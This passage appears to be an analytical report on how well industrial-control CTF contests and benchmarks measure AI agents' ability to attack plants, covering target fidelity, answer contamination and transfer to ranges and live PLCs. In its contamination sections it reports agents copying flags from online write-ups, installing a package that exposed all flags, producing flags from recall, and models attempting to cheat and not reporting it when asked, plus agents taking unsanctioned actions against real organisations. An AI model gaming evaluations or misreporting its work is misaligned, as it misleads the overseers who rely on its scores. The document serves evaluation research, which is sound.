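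Time limits testing on real equipment as much as money does. Each team in the 2016 SWaT contest had three hours on the plant. At that rate, 100 attempts by an AI agent would take 300 hours, or twelve and a half days of continuous operation, not counting the time to refill tanks and restore settings. An evaluator with 100 virtual copies of the plant could finish in three hours.

Software also makes it easier to give every contestant the same starting conditions. Holm and colleagues list advantages of virtualisation such as running several systems on one computer, changing their configuration with scripts and isolating an attack from other networks. Khan and colleagues required their own training range to provide isolated parallel copies and to be accessible without special hardware or software.

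*A Survey of Honeypots and Honeynets for Internet of Things* (2021) describes Honeyd+, a system designed to present one physical PLC as several honeypots by forwarding messages to it. This would suit a contest where players only read data, but if one player stopped the controller, it would stop for everyone.

Safety also limits what organisers can allow on physical equipment. The SWaT judges, for example, cut short the attack on the chemical dosing. On a simulated plant, an agent can continue until the tank bursts, and the organisers can then restore the starting state. However, the result depends on how well the simulation represents equipment under conditions that its designers may never have observed.

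Some tests, such as an artefact challenge about a stolen password, do not need physical equipment. *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026) recommends real devices and processes for research such as detecting anomalies in operating data, but accepts less realistic process data for other purposes. It also warns that abstract models can oversimplify the equipment.

### What a physical rig adds

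Locked Shields, an annual defence exercise that a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia has run since 2010, shows what organisers can build with more resources. For the 2026 exercise, the SANS Institute (2026) built a power generation system with 100 virtual machines and nearly 70 physical industrial control assets, including PLCs, operator screens, workstations and supporting network equipment. Sixteen teams had to keep a national-scale grid running while others attacked it. If the teams shared the physical assets equally, each would have about four.

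On the rig, each action did more than change a stored value. According to SANS, teams could see turbines slow down, breakers open and generating capacity fall. They had to maintain power generation and communication while keeping control of the equipment, so a defender who blocked an attack by shutting down the controls would still have failed.

In a press release about its own product, SANS said the system was "not a replica". The equipment was real, but the national grid was evidently simulated, so the phrase does not mean that teams ran a power station. The rig seems closest to a real PLC with a simulated process, on a much larger scale than the wind turbine that Pironti and colleagues built.

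Unlike most automated tests, the exercise also had human defenders, who could notice a falling output and take back control from an attacker. But Locked Shields tests the defending teams, and its attackers work for the organisers. Its rankings would not measure an AI attacker unless the organisers gave an agent that role and scored it separately.

### Which claims each target can support

*An Industrial Control System Testbed Based on Emulation, Physical Devices and Simulation* describes a testbed that can run at different levels of fidelity for finding vulnerabilities, evaluating products and certifying systems. Likewise, the fidelity of a contest's targets should suit the claims made from its scores.

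| Target | What a success can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded file | The agent can interpret industrial traffic or logs | Whether it can interact with a device |
| Protocol imitator | It can send valid requests and commands | Whether the commands would change a process |
| Software PLC with a simulated process | It can produce an effect despite running control logic | Whether it can handle a commercial PLC |
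| Emulated firmware | It can find or exploit a flaw in the manufacturer's code as emulated | Whether the exploit works on the device |
| Real PLC with a simulated process | It can attack that PLC and affect the modelled process | Whether a physical process would respond in the same way |
| Real PLC with a real process | It can produce the effect on that installation | Whether it can do so at another site, against other staff and safeguards |

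Even tests on real hardware support claims only about similar hardware. Pironti and colleagues could not fully reproduce Stuxnet on their rig because it used a Siemens S7-1200, while the malware checks for particular configurations of two other Siemens models. An agent may likewise succeed against one PLC and fail against another.

The claims a contest can support also depend on what the agent must do to get the flag. If a contest on a working water plant awards the flag for logging in to a PLC, a success shows only that the agent can log in. The organisers would have to measure the water level to support a claim that the agent can flood a tank.

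## Whether the answers were already known

The fourth premise, that the answers were not already known, fails if:

- the exact challenge and its flag were in the model's training data
- the agent found a write-up, a published account of the solution, by searching during the test
- the challenge was a near copy of an older one, so an old solution worked with small changes

An agent may also know the general technique from manuals, textbooks and write-ups. This doesn't undermine the premise, because an attacker's agent can use public knowledge too.

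*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025), a report from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where a model gets information that improperly reveals the answer. To decide what is improper, CAISI asks whether the information would be available in the real setting the test imitates.

A score is misleading if the agent has memorised the flag or a write-up of the challenge, because an agent attacking a real plant could not look up a flag and would rarely find instructions for attacking that particular installation. Prior knowledge of a technique does not make the score misleading, since the agent could also look up a manufacturer's manual or a published warning about a flaw in a PLC during a real attack.

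Scores are harder to interpret when a challenge is a near copy of an old one. If an agent solves it because of the resemblance, the score is fair evidence about plants like those in write-ups but weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. Include Security's contestant thinks easier challenges are often minor variations on earlier ones. He also reports that language models do less well on some kinds of cryptography with few write-ups. They might also do worse on industrial challenges for the same reason, but nobody seems to have tested this.

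What counts as contamination also depends on the claim a test is meant to support. In one CAISI test, models have to exploit a published software flaw. They may download the program's source code but may not look up exploit code, although a real attacker would use it. The ban makes sense because the test measures whether a model can write an exploit. There would be good reason to lift the ban in a test of whether an agent can break into an unpatched plant.

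### Measurements from general contests

Nobody appears to have measured contamination in industrial challenges specifically. The available evidence comes from general CTF benchmarks, which are mostly collections of old contest challenges.

In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) ran two scaffolds with three models on 180 NYU CTF Bench challenges from 2017 to 2023 and on five live contests in 2025. With up to three attempts at each challenge, the agents solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the new ones. Ratings from CTFtime, a website that tracks contests, suggest that the two sets were about equally hard. But Lee and colleagues call these ratings a coarse measure and say they cannot cleanly separate difficulty from contamination.

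Lee and colleagues then gave one scaffold a web search tool and tested it on the old challenges. Its solve rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, a gain of 62 solves across 540 combinations of model and challenge. In the logs, they counted 71 attempts to use published answers, 63 by copying a flag and 8 by using a write-up. In one run, the agent installed a public software package for the benchmark that gave access to every flag. Looking up answers could explain the whole increase, although the agent also used search legitimately, to read about techniques.

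In a third experiment, Lee and colleagues told agents not to use prior knowledge of the challenge. The solve rate fell from 13.6% (49 of 360) to 9.7% (35 of 360). They attribute the drop to contamination, but the evidence is weak. It is hard to check whether a model obeyed, and the instruction may also have discouraged agents from using other useful knowledge. The drop is also only about 1.6 standard errors if the results are independent.

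Other evaluators have found far fewer copied answers. When CAISI searched its old Cybench logs, it found three cases in which GPT-5 used an online solution and one in which o3 did. Hamin and Edelman report that such cases make up at least 0.3% of logs. Models often tried to guess Cybench flags but never succeeded.

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges from four benchmarks. Language models labelled each step in the logs, and people reviewed the cases in which a flag first appeared in the agent's reasoning. Of the 1,056 flags the agents recovered, 72.9% followed an attack the agent had carried out, 10.9% were worked out by reasoning, and 16.2% had neither kind of support.

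In 151 of the cases with unsupported flags, the flag was visible without the intended attack. Only 17 cases, or 1.6% of all recovered flags, involved recall or lookup. In one, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it was supposed to analyse, but called the challenge "well-known" and produced the flag anyway. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target, so it found the organisers' write-up on GitHub and took the flag from there.

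However, the 17 cases do not include every kind of contamination. Milner and colleagues count a solve as genuine if the flag appears after a real attack, even if the agent was following the steps of a write-up it remembered.

Two studies suggest that published solutions do not always help much. In *AICrypto* (2025), a cryptography benchmark, models tended to do worse on the 85 challenges that had official solutions online than on the 65 that did not. Organisers may have published solutions mainly for harder challenges, and players may have written up some of the other 65, so the comparison does not rule out contamination. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten challenges that all had public write-ups, which were filtered out of the models' search results. The best model still completed only 35% of the intermediate steps on average.

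The largest effect was in Lee and colleagues' search experiment, where the agent was told to begin with a web search and the benchmark's flags were online. The experiment shows how badly looking up answers can distort a score, but not how much it usually does.

Memorised answers are easy to confuse with ones an agent looked up. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists Lee and colleagues' 71 cases as "memorization events", but the agents found those answers online during the test. Blocking internet access would have prevented those lookups, though it doesn't stop a model from recalling answers it has memorised.

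### Why industrial contests may be prone to contamination

The best-supported reason is that few industrial challenges are public. Evaluators who need them will keep reusing the same ones while solutions accumulate online. *CritBench* (2026), a benchmark about electricity substations, has 81 tasks, and the 2025 Dragos contest had about 34. General benchmarks can also be small (Cybench has only 40 challenges), but their evaluators can replace old tasks with ones from hundreds of new contests a year.

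Organisers may also reuse rigs and training kits from year to year, because a water plant is too expensive to rebuild for each contest. Players in the 2016 SWaT contest could already find answers to trivia questions in research papers about the plant. Such material may plausibly help agents in later contests on the same equipment, but no source measures this.

Organisers may draw on a small stock of public traffic recordings, though this is only plausible, not established. S4 released recordings from its 2015 contest, and another organiser could build a challenge from them. An agent might then recognise the recording, even if the question was new.

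Manufacturers often document default passwords in their manuals, and a contest may rely on one. It is unclear whether industrial contests often do this, but it would not invalidate the score, because an agent that tries a documented password is doing what an attacker would do. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list default credentials among the weaknesses that remain on real industrial products months after someone reports them.

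### New on the day, public the next month

A live contest removes most of the risk that an agent has memorised the flags or can find published solutions. The Dragos challenges opened on 29 October 2025, so alias1 could not have learned them in training unless someone had leaked them or Dragos had reused old ones. Players would not normally have published solutions yet. In this respect, CAI's result is better evidence than a score on an old benchmark. Some challenges could still have been near copies of ones from earlier years, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues do not discuss contamination among their study's limitations.

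The protection did not last long. Their November 2025 paper explains how CAI solved danger.exe and prints the hints, the commands and the complete flag. A model trained on the paper could answer the challenge without opening the file, and an agent with web access could look up the answer. This flag is worth only 2% of the contest's points, but cvestone's record also makes parts of other challenges public. A score on the 2025 Dragos challenges would now be weaker evidence than it was during the contest.

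AI developers may also train on challenges directly. The person who led challenge design for RITSEC's 2026 contest writes on her blog, sylvie.fyi, that she cannot stop AI laboratories from using her challenges as training data. She also reports that two teams she banned appeared to be run by employees of AI companies. Contest platforms are a source of both tests and training material, according to He and colleagues, who list Cipher, a model trained on 300 write-ups of Hack The Box challenges.

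### A before-and-after comparison

If a model has memorised old challenges, it should do better on those from before its training cut-off (the date its training data ends) than on equally hard later ones. This is difficult to test with industrial challenges, as an invented example shows.

Suppose an evaluator has 34 challenges from each of two Dragos contests, one before the model's cut-off and one after. With the internet blocked, the agent solves 20 of the older challenges and 15 of the newer ones. Its solve rates are 59% and 44%, a gap of 15 percentage points. The standard error of the gap is:

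√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two solve rates, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of challenges. The result is about 12 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −9 to 38. The gap could be due to contamination or to chance.

The evaluator would need nearly 180 challenges on each side to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real gap of this size. That is more than five years of Dragos contests for each side. Lee and colleagues had about that many challenges. Running the agent repeatedly would measure its ability on these 68 challenges more precisely, but the evaluator would still need a larger set. Comparing results within a single category would be even less useful, since the 2025 contest had only five ICS traffic challenges. CritBench cannot provide the comparison either, because there are no older CritBench tasks for a model trained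 before the benchmark's release in 2026.

The newer challenges may also be harder, and the evaluator could use human results to adjust for this. If human teams solved 50% of the older challenges and 40% of the newer ones, difficulty might explain 10 of the 15 points. This adjustment is rough, because challenges that are hard for people are not always hard for agents, and some human teams may have used AI.

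A write-up may appear months after its contest, so a challenge from before a model's training cut-off may not have had a public solution by then. The evaluator would need to know when solutions appeared, not just when the contest took place.

### Remedies and what they miss

Some remedies prevent an agent from using a known answer, while others help an evaluator detect that it has. None covers every case.

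| Remedy | Flag in training data | Write-up found during the test | Near copy of an old challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing older and newer tasks | Detects it, given enough tasks | No | No |
| Randomised flags | Defeats a memorised flag | Defeats a copied flag, but not a copied method | No |
| Altered register maps or process values | Only if the flag changes too | Defeats exact copying of the steps | Partly |
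| Private challenge set | Prevents it until the set leaks | Prevents it until the set leaks | No |
| Blocked internet | No | Prevents it | No |
| Reading the solution logs | Detects a flag that appears without work | Detects it | Rarely |

Randomising flags is easy when the flag is an arbitrary string. For danger.exe, organisers would only have to put a new string in the program. If an agent then submits the flag from the published paper, the evaluator knows it has used an old answer. But the answers to some Dragos challenges are facts, such as a timestamp in a traffic recording, so organisers would have to alter the evidence to change them.

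*Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) uses a related method to detect copying. It compares the results of giving an agent a correct value and a matching wrong one. An evaluator could adapt this by planting a write-up with a false flag, since an agent that submits that flag has copied it.

Evaluators can also change the equipment in industrial challenges. They can move a tank's level to a different Modbus register, which is realistic because register layouts differ between sites. To succeed, an agent must then work out the new layout, because repeating the steps of an old write-up will fail. Changing process values can test understanding in a similar way. If the floor area of the tank in the earlier example doubles to 2 square metres, the tank takes 100 seconds to overflow instead of 50, so a memorised time is wrong.

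However, changes of this kind may be too shallow to reveal whether an agent remembers the method. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) generated altered versions of known challenges while keeping the method of attack the same. The 13 agent configurations they tested coped well with renamed and inserted code but did worse when the code was more heavily disguised. Their success with the lighter changes shows that the agents did not need the exact text, but they could still have remembered the method. The weaker results on heavily disguised code do not prove contamination either, because Honarvar and colleagues attribute them to the need for more sophisticated tool use.

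The answers to a private challenge set are unpublished, but the set may still contain near copies of public challenges. Searching training data for matching text will not reliably find these copies, because paraphrases and near-duplicates can escape such checks (*BAITBENCH*, 2026). *BAITBENCH* also warns that repeatedly scoring systems on the same hidden set can leak information about the answers. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests that developers consider sharing solutions only on request.

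Even a secret test needs protection while it is running. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) says that a hidden set is compromised as soon as it is reachable online, and calls network isolation the main control available. But blocking all internet access also stops agents from consulting manuals, which a real attacker could do. For cybersecurity tests, CAISI compromises by letting agents visit selected websites and install software packages. This might not have stopped the agent that got its flags from a package. Blocking access also doesn't help if the answer is already in the test environment, as CAISI discovered when agents found a Cybench flag in a configuration file.

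The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gives agents open internet access in some tests. In one such test in July 2026, agents took unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Blocking agents' internet access can therefore protect outsiders as well as the validity of the score.

Logs can show where a flag came from, but only if someone examines them closely. Milner and colleagues tried a simple detector that looked for keywords in the command that first produced the flag. It marked as suspicious 28.2% of the flags that followed a real attack and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it was almost useless. A text search can be legitimate analysis in one challenge and a shortcut in another. CAISI's AI-based reviewers were more reliable when given the intended solution for comparison.

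Asking an agent whether it looked up the answers is not enough to establish whether it did. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating in cybersecurity evaluations attempted it, and that models did not reliably report it when asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the five models attempted to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. These figures cover all kinds of rule-breaking, not just looked-up answers.

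Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues could check their logs of the 32 Dragos solves and report whether any flag came from a website or appeared before the agent had done the work needed to find it.

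## Whether contest skill carries over to ranges and running controllers

An agent may score well in a contest without cheating, on challenges it has never seen, and still fail against a more realistic target. A test's predictive validity is how well its scores forecast later performance. Testing specialists check the predictive validity of a school entrance exam by comparing each pupil's score with their later grades. They often express the result as a correlation, which is 1 when scores and grades rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

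To test an industrial contest this way, an evaluator would run the same agents on its challenges and on a more realistic target, such as a cyber range or a PLC that controls a simulated process. Each agent would keep the same scaffold and the same limits on tokens and time. Otherwise a difference in results might come from the set-up, as it did when Palisade used a scaffold poorly suited to remote machines in a contest full of them.

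The test would also need a fair number of agents. With five agents, a correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.5 to 0.98, so the true correlation could even be negative. With 20 agents, the interval would be about 0.4 to 0.9.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether skill in an industrial contest carries over to ranges or running controllers. The nearest evidence comes from evaluators who ran the same models on both standalone tasks and ranges, or on both files and live devices.

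### Expert tasks and an industrial range

AISI tests models on both CTF tasks and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack has to succeed at several connected steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level CTF tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

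The same model could not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's range for operational technology. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system and reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed to complete it. Both models got stuck on the IT steps that come before the control system.

These failures are poor evidence about the models' OT skills, because an agent that cannot pass an early step in a chained test never attempts the later ones. AISI likewise warns that the result does not necessarily show that Mythos Preview is bad at attacks in OT environments.

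AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The model also finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

The 73% on expert tasks and the 3 in 10 on Cooling Tower are not directly comparable because they come from different versions of the model. The version that scored 73% never completed Cooling Tower. The budgets also differed, at up to 50 million tokens for an expert task and 100 million for a range.

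No Cooling Tower result for a newer model seems to be public. AISI's latest range, Zero Energy, simulates a research company's IT network and has no industrial equipment. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no human defenders. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Given these results, the newest models would probably get through IT steps that stopped models in April, but the results don't show whether they could attack the control system at the end of Cooling Tower.

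### Seven steps at 73% each

A simple calculation shows how an agent can do well on separate tasks and badly on a chain. Suppose each of Cooling Tower's seven steps were as hard as an average expert CTF task, and success at one step had no bearing on the next. An agent with a 73% chance at each step would complete the whole range with a probability of:

0.73⁷ ≈ 0.11

With an 11% success rate, the agent would fail ten attempts in a row about 31% of the time, so the early version's failure on Cooling Tower does not contradict its high CTF score. AISI did not publish how many attempts that version made.

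The same calculation greatly underestimates Mythos Preview's success on The Last Ones. With 32 steps at 73% each, the model would finish about once in 24,000 attempts, but it finished three times in ten. The result also depends on what counts as a step. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the range groups its 32 steps into nine milestones, and nine milestones at 73% each would give a 6% chance of finishing.

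One likely reason for the error is that many steps in The Last Ones are much easier than an expert CTF task. An agent on a range can also spend most of its budget on whichever step gives it trouble.

The assumption of independence is doubtful too, because the steps draw on some of the same skills. Suppose an agent has a 96% chance of success at each step on half of all ranges, where the software is familiar, and a 50% chance at each step on the other half. Its average success rate for a single step is still 73%. But it completes 75% of its attempts on the familiar ranges and less than 1% on the others, or 38% overall, which is more than three times the 11% from the first calculation.

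Dependence between steps can also lower the chance of success. An agent may overlook a password that it needs four steps later, or break something it has to use afterwards. If it cannot do one step at all, it cannot finish, even if it is excellent at the other six. This may have happened with the early version of Mythos Preview.

Multiplying the success rates for individual steps gives an agent's chance of completing the whole chain if each rate is the chance of passing that step after passing all the earlier ones. A CTF average doesn't measure this, and an evaluator can only measure it by running the chain.

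### What a chain adds to its parts

CTF challenges usually test one skill, and the contestant starts each one fresh. On a range, the agent has to decide what to try next, keep track of the access it has gained, and recover from its own mistakes.

Irregular, a company that tests the cyber capabilities of AI models, reports in *CyScenarioBench* that models commonly did well at individual tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but failed when they had to put the tasks in sequence, follow an operation that branched, or fix errors they had caused. Models have since improved, and the company's later *Introducing SOLVE+* states that they can now chain tasks into full operations.

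An October 2026 study by the security company Frenos suggests that AI models still have gaps in their ability to attack industrial targets. It tested ten models on 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 complete attack plans and 576 simulated runs. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the best three models produced workable plans between 89.5% and 92.9% of the time, but that some plans left out essential steps or assumed access the attacker did not have. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi*, a Turkish report on the same study, puts the three models' rate of full success at 17.9% to 31.9%.

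Neither report explains what separates a "workable" plan from a full success, and Frenos did not name the models, so the figures are hard to interpret. Still, the study's result can be summarised as either 90% or 30%, depending on whether evaluators give credit for a mostly complete chain.

### Three successes in ten

The newer Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, but ten attempts are too few to show how reliably it can do so. The exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 6.7% to 65.2%.

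The result is therefore consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 10% to over 50%. It also leaves some doubt about whether the newer version is better at Cooling Tower than the older one. If the older version also had ten attempts and the two were equally good, all three successes would fall to the newer version by chance about one time in ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones makes a real improvement more likely, although those samples are just as small.

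An evaluator would need about 80 attempts to estimate a success rate of 30% to within 10 percentage points. Help Net Security reports a median cost of $168 for a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy. At that price, 80 runs would cost about $13,400, which a government institute could afford. A run on Cooling Tower may cost more or less.

More attempts would only improve the estimate for Cooling Tower. To find out how much success varies between plants, AISI would need several industrial ranges with different equipment and processes.

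Three successes show that the model can sometimes complete the range. That may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly without being noticed. AISI's two original ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they do not show how many tries an attacker would get at a defended plant.

### From substation files to live devices

*CritBench* allows a closer comparison because it tests the same five models on industrial files and on live targets. Its 81 tasks concern electricity substations that use IEC 61850, a family of standards for communication between power-grid devices. In 30 tasks, the agent gets configuration files, mostly for real hardware, and must find facts such as how many overcurrent protection functions a relay has. Another 30 provide recordings of network traffic from substations.

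In the other 21 tasks, the agent communicates over a network with a software version of a protection device. Some tasks only require it to collect information, while others require it to change a setting or switch a circuit breaker. When a task requires a change, the evaluation software checks the device's state rather than relying on the agent's account. Some tasks give partial credit.

The researchers ran the tests with and without CritLayer, a set of tools that handles the industrial protocols for the agent. Without it, agents mostly had to work from the command line. The table gives average scores in per cent, first without the tools and then with them.

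| Model | Files | Traffic recordings | Live devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.7 → 94.7 | 85.0 → 93.3 | 60.1 → 98.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 80.5 → 96.9 | 90.0 → 86.7 | 25.5 → 82.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 86.4 → 97.4 | 75.0 → 86.7 | 31.2 → 82.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.3 → 96.1 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 48.3 → 76.6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 46.7 → 79.1 | 23.3 → 33.3 | 39.9 → 57.2 |

Without the tools, every model did worse on live devices than on files. Qwen3.5 fell from 80.5% to 25.5%. *CritBench* reports that models had learned the terminology of the standards but had trouble keeping track of a sequence of actions. They often tried to write to status variables that a client can only read, and some got stuck in loops when a device returned an unfamiliar response or none at all.

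File scores were also a poor guide to which models would do best on live devices. GPT-5 nano was by far the worst with files, yet it beat Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5 on the live tasks. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.2, where 1 would mean the models finished in the same order.

With the tools, however, GPT-5.1 did better on live devices than on files, and the rank correlation between the traffic and live scores rose from −0.1 to almost 1. Five models are too few to put much trust in these correlations, but the changes are large. Adding tools raised GPT-5.1's live score by 38 percentage points and barely changed its file score. An evaluator with only the file scores could not have predicted that, and an attacker could write similar tools.

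CritBench's software device is not connected to a power grid that could counteract a change, so a high live score is mainly evidence that an agent can use the protocols.

### From a valid read to a physical effect

In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how agents perform when the process counteracts their actions. They connected four commercial PLCs, from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, to simulations of four processes: a single tank, a heating process, combined mixing and evaporation, and four connected tanks. Each agent started with network access to a PLC, a description of the process, a harmful objective and limited readings from the process. It did not know which protocol the PLC used, which addresses controlled the equipment, or what the control program did.

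Five models attempted all 16 combinations of PLC and process three times each, for a total of 240 runs. All the models used the same scaffold, with a limit of 100 actions and one hour per run. Before the tests, Zhou and colleagues confirmed that each process stayed stable without interference and that a script with full knowledge of the system could achieve the objective, so an agent's failure could not be due to an impossible task.

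They then recorded how far each run got, using network traffic and measurements from the simulation instead of the agent's own claims.

| Stage | Runs that reached it | Share of runs from the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the PLC's communication service | 191 of 240 | 80% |
| Reading valid data from the PLC | 142 | 74% |
| Writing a value that the PLC accepted | 141 | 99% |
| Writing to a value that the control loop uses | 137 | 97% |
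| Disturbing the process for 5 seconds | 115 | 84% |
| Achieving the full objective for 30 seconds | 75 | 65% |

Agents that could read data from a PLC could almost always write to it too. Of the 142 runs with a valid read, only five failed to make a write that the control loop used. Another 22 made such a write but did not disturb the process, and 40 disturbed it but could not maintain the full objective for 30 seconds. The remaining 75 succeeded, or 31% of all runs and 53% of those with a valid read.

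A contest that awards its flag for an accepted write would therefore have counted 141 successes, compared with 75 in PLCBench. Agents would have seemed almost twice as successful as they were at producing a chosen physical effect, which is one of the skills needed to attack a plant.

The later failures depended on the process. After agents wrote to a value that the control loop used, they achieved the objective in 25 of 34 runs on the single tank but only 11 of 33 on the four connected tanks. The four-tank objective was to fill one tank almost to the top while keeping another about half full, and changing one tank affected the others. In the heating process, the objective required at least 130°C, but an automatic trip forced cooling above 135°C, so an agent that simply turned up the heat would soon trigger the trip.

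More information about the process made these problems easier. In 90 runs on the Siemens and Schneider PLCs, agents achieved the objective 38 times. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the runs with extra readings, such as intermediate physical variables and the state of the control loop, they achieved it 57 times. The agents were no better at communicating with the PLC, so the improvement came from understanding or controlling the process better.

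GPT-5.5 got stuck on the IT steps of the Cooling Tower range, but its PLCBench results show that it can attack controllers, at least in that benchmark's laboratory set-ups. It achieved the objective in 38 of its 48 PLCBench runs (79%) and succeeded at least once on every combination of PLC and process. The two tests used different scaffolds and budgets.

The four models other than GPT-5.5 succeeded in 37 of 192 runs. Much of the gap came from two PLCs with less familiar protocols. On the Beckhoff PLC, agents found the communication service in all 60 runs but read data in only 12. On the Mitsubishi PLC, they found the service in 12 runs and read data in all 12. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash accounted for all 24 of these reads. Success at each stage therefore depended heavily on the model and the equipment. Even among runs where a write affected the control loop, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of 40,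 while the other models succeeded in 37 of 97.

Zhou and colleagues also ran the five models on a software PLC, with the same processes, scaffold and budget. This is the closest published comparison between an emulated target and real equipment for AI agents. The agents achieved the objective in 30 of 60 runs (50%), compared with 31% on the real PLCs, so testing only on the software PLC would have overstated their success on real equipment.

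However, the difference may have little to do with hardware. The software PLC used only Modbus, while the real PLCs used four protocols, and agents read data in 58 of 60 runs on the real PLC that used Modbus. The software PLC was easier to communicate with, but it apparently did not make the process easier to control. Once agents had written to a value that the control loop used, they succeeded 55% of the time on the real PLCs and 50% on the software PLC.

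PLCBench starts after the intrusion, so it doesn't test whether an agent can reach the control network. It involved only one controller at a time, and its PLCs accepted writes from anyone who could reach them. Its processes were simplified simulations, with no operators there to intervene. The 79% for GPT-5.5 was estimated under those conditions, so it would be a poor estimate of the model's chance of damaging a working plant.

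### Following a trend and making a forecast

Contest-style tests seem to track the general progress of AI agents. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its separate cyber tasks, then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI compares this with a doubling time of 4.2 months on software tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. Such similar rates on different tasks would be surprising if the scores reflected only skill at puzzles.

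Models have also improved on separate tasks before improving on ranges. They began to complete AISI's expert CTF tasks in about April 2025. A model first finished The Last Ones a year later, and Cooling Tower followed within weeks. The CTF results alone would have given early warning that longer attacks were becoming feasible. This is only one sequence of events, though, and the next delay could be much shorter or longer.

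Separate tasks are also practical because an evaluator can test every new model on dozens of them, whereas AISI gave Mythos Preview only ten attempts at The Last Ones.

A test can track a general trend and still be bad at predicting what a particular agent will do. Height and vocabulary are strongly correlated across a whole school because both increase with age, but height is a poor guide to vocabulary within a class of ten-year-olds. Newer AI models likewise tend to be better at both CTF tasks and ranges, so a correlation across several years of models may show only that both abilities have improved, and not that the better of two current models at CTF tasks would also be better at attacking a plant. A fair test of predictive validity would therefore compare agents from about the same date.

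The few comparisons between recent models give little reason to think that high scores on separate tasks carry over to ranges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol on separate network attack tasks. On AISI's Zero Energy range, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. The two organisations used different set-ups, but the six-point gap on the separate tasks gave little indication of how much the models would differ on the range.

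Part of the problem is that separate tasks have become too easy. Even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in AISI's collection on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. When every strong agent gets nearly full marks, the scores can't show which of them could finish a range.

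The evidence that scores follow general progress comes mostly from IT security and software tasks, whereas an industrial contest like Dragos' consists largely of files to analyse. CritBench's file tasks are the closest equivalent that also has corresponding results on live devices. When agents had no special tools, their scores on the file tasks were a weak guide to how they did on the devices. If conditions stay similar, it is reasonable to conclude from rising scores at successive Dragos contests that agents are improving at this kind of file analysis, but there is no known way to convert a score into the probability that an agent could flood a tank.

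A direct test would not be especially difficult. The 240 runs on real PLCs took 118 hours of equipment time. At the same rate, 20 agents would need about 470 hours, or roughly five days with all four PLCs running in parallel. Dragos or another organiser could give the same agents its old challenges under matching conditions, using unpublished ones where possible. The correlation between the two sets of results would be the first direct measurement of how well an industrial contest predicts success against a running controller.

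## What agents have done with real equipment and in a real intrusion

The evidence about agents outside contests and benchmarks comes mainly from four published cases. An attacker used Claude against a Mexican water utility. A US national laboratory had Claude re-create an attack on a model water plant. A security company had Claude adapt an exploit to a physical controller. Alias Robotics, which entered CAI in the Dragos contest, claims that CAI took control of commercial heat pumps.

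None of these cases was a controlled test, but each had an agent face at least one thing that puzzle-board contests lack, such as a target nobody had pointed out, a problem that might have no solution, defenders who respond, or mistakes that can't be undone.

### The Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the campaign and asked Dragos to examine the part about Monterrey's water and drainage utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files, mostly malicious scripts that the models had written.

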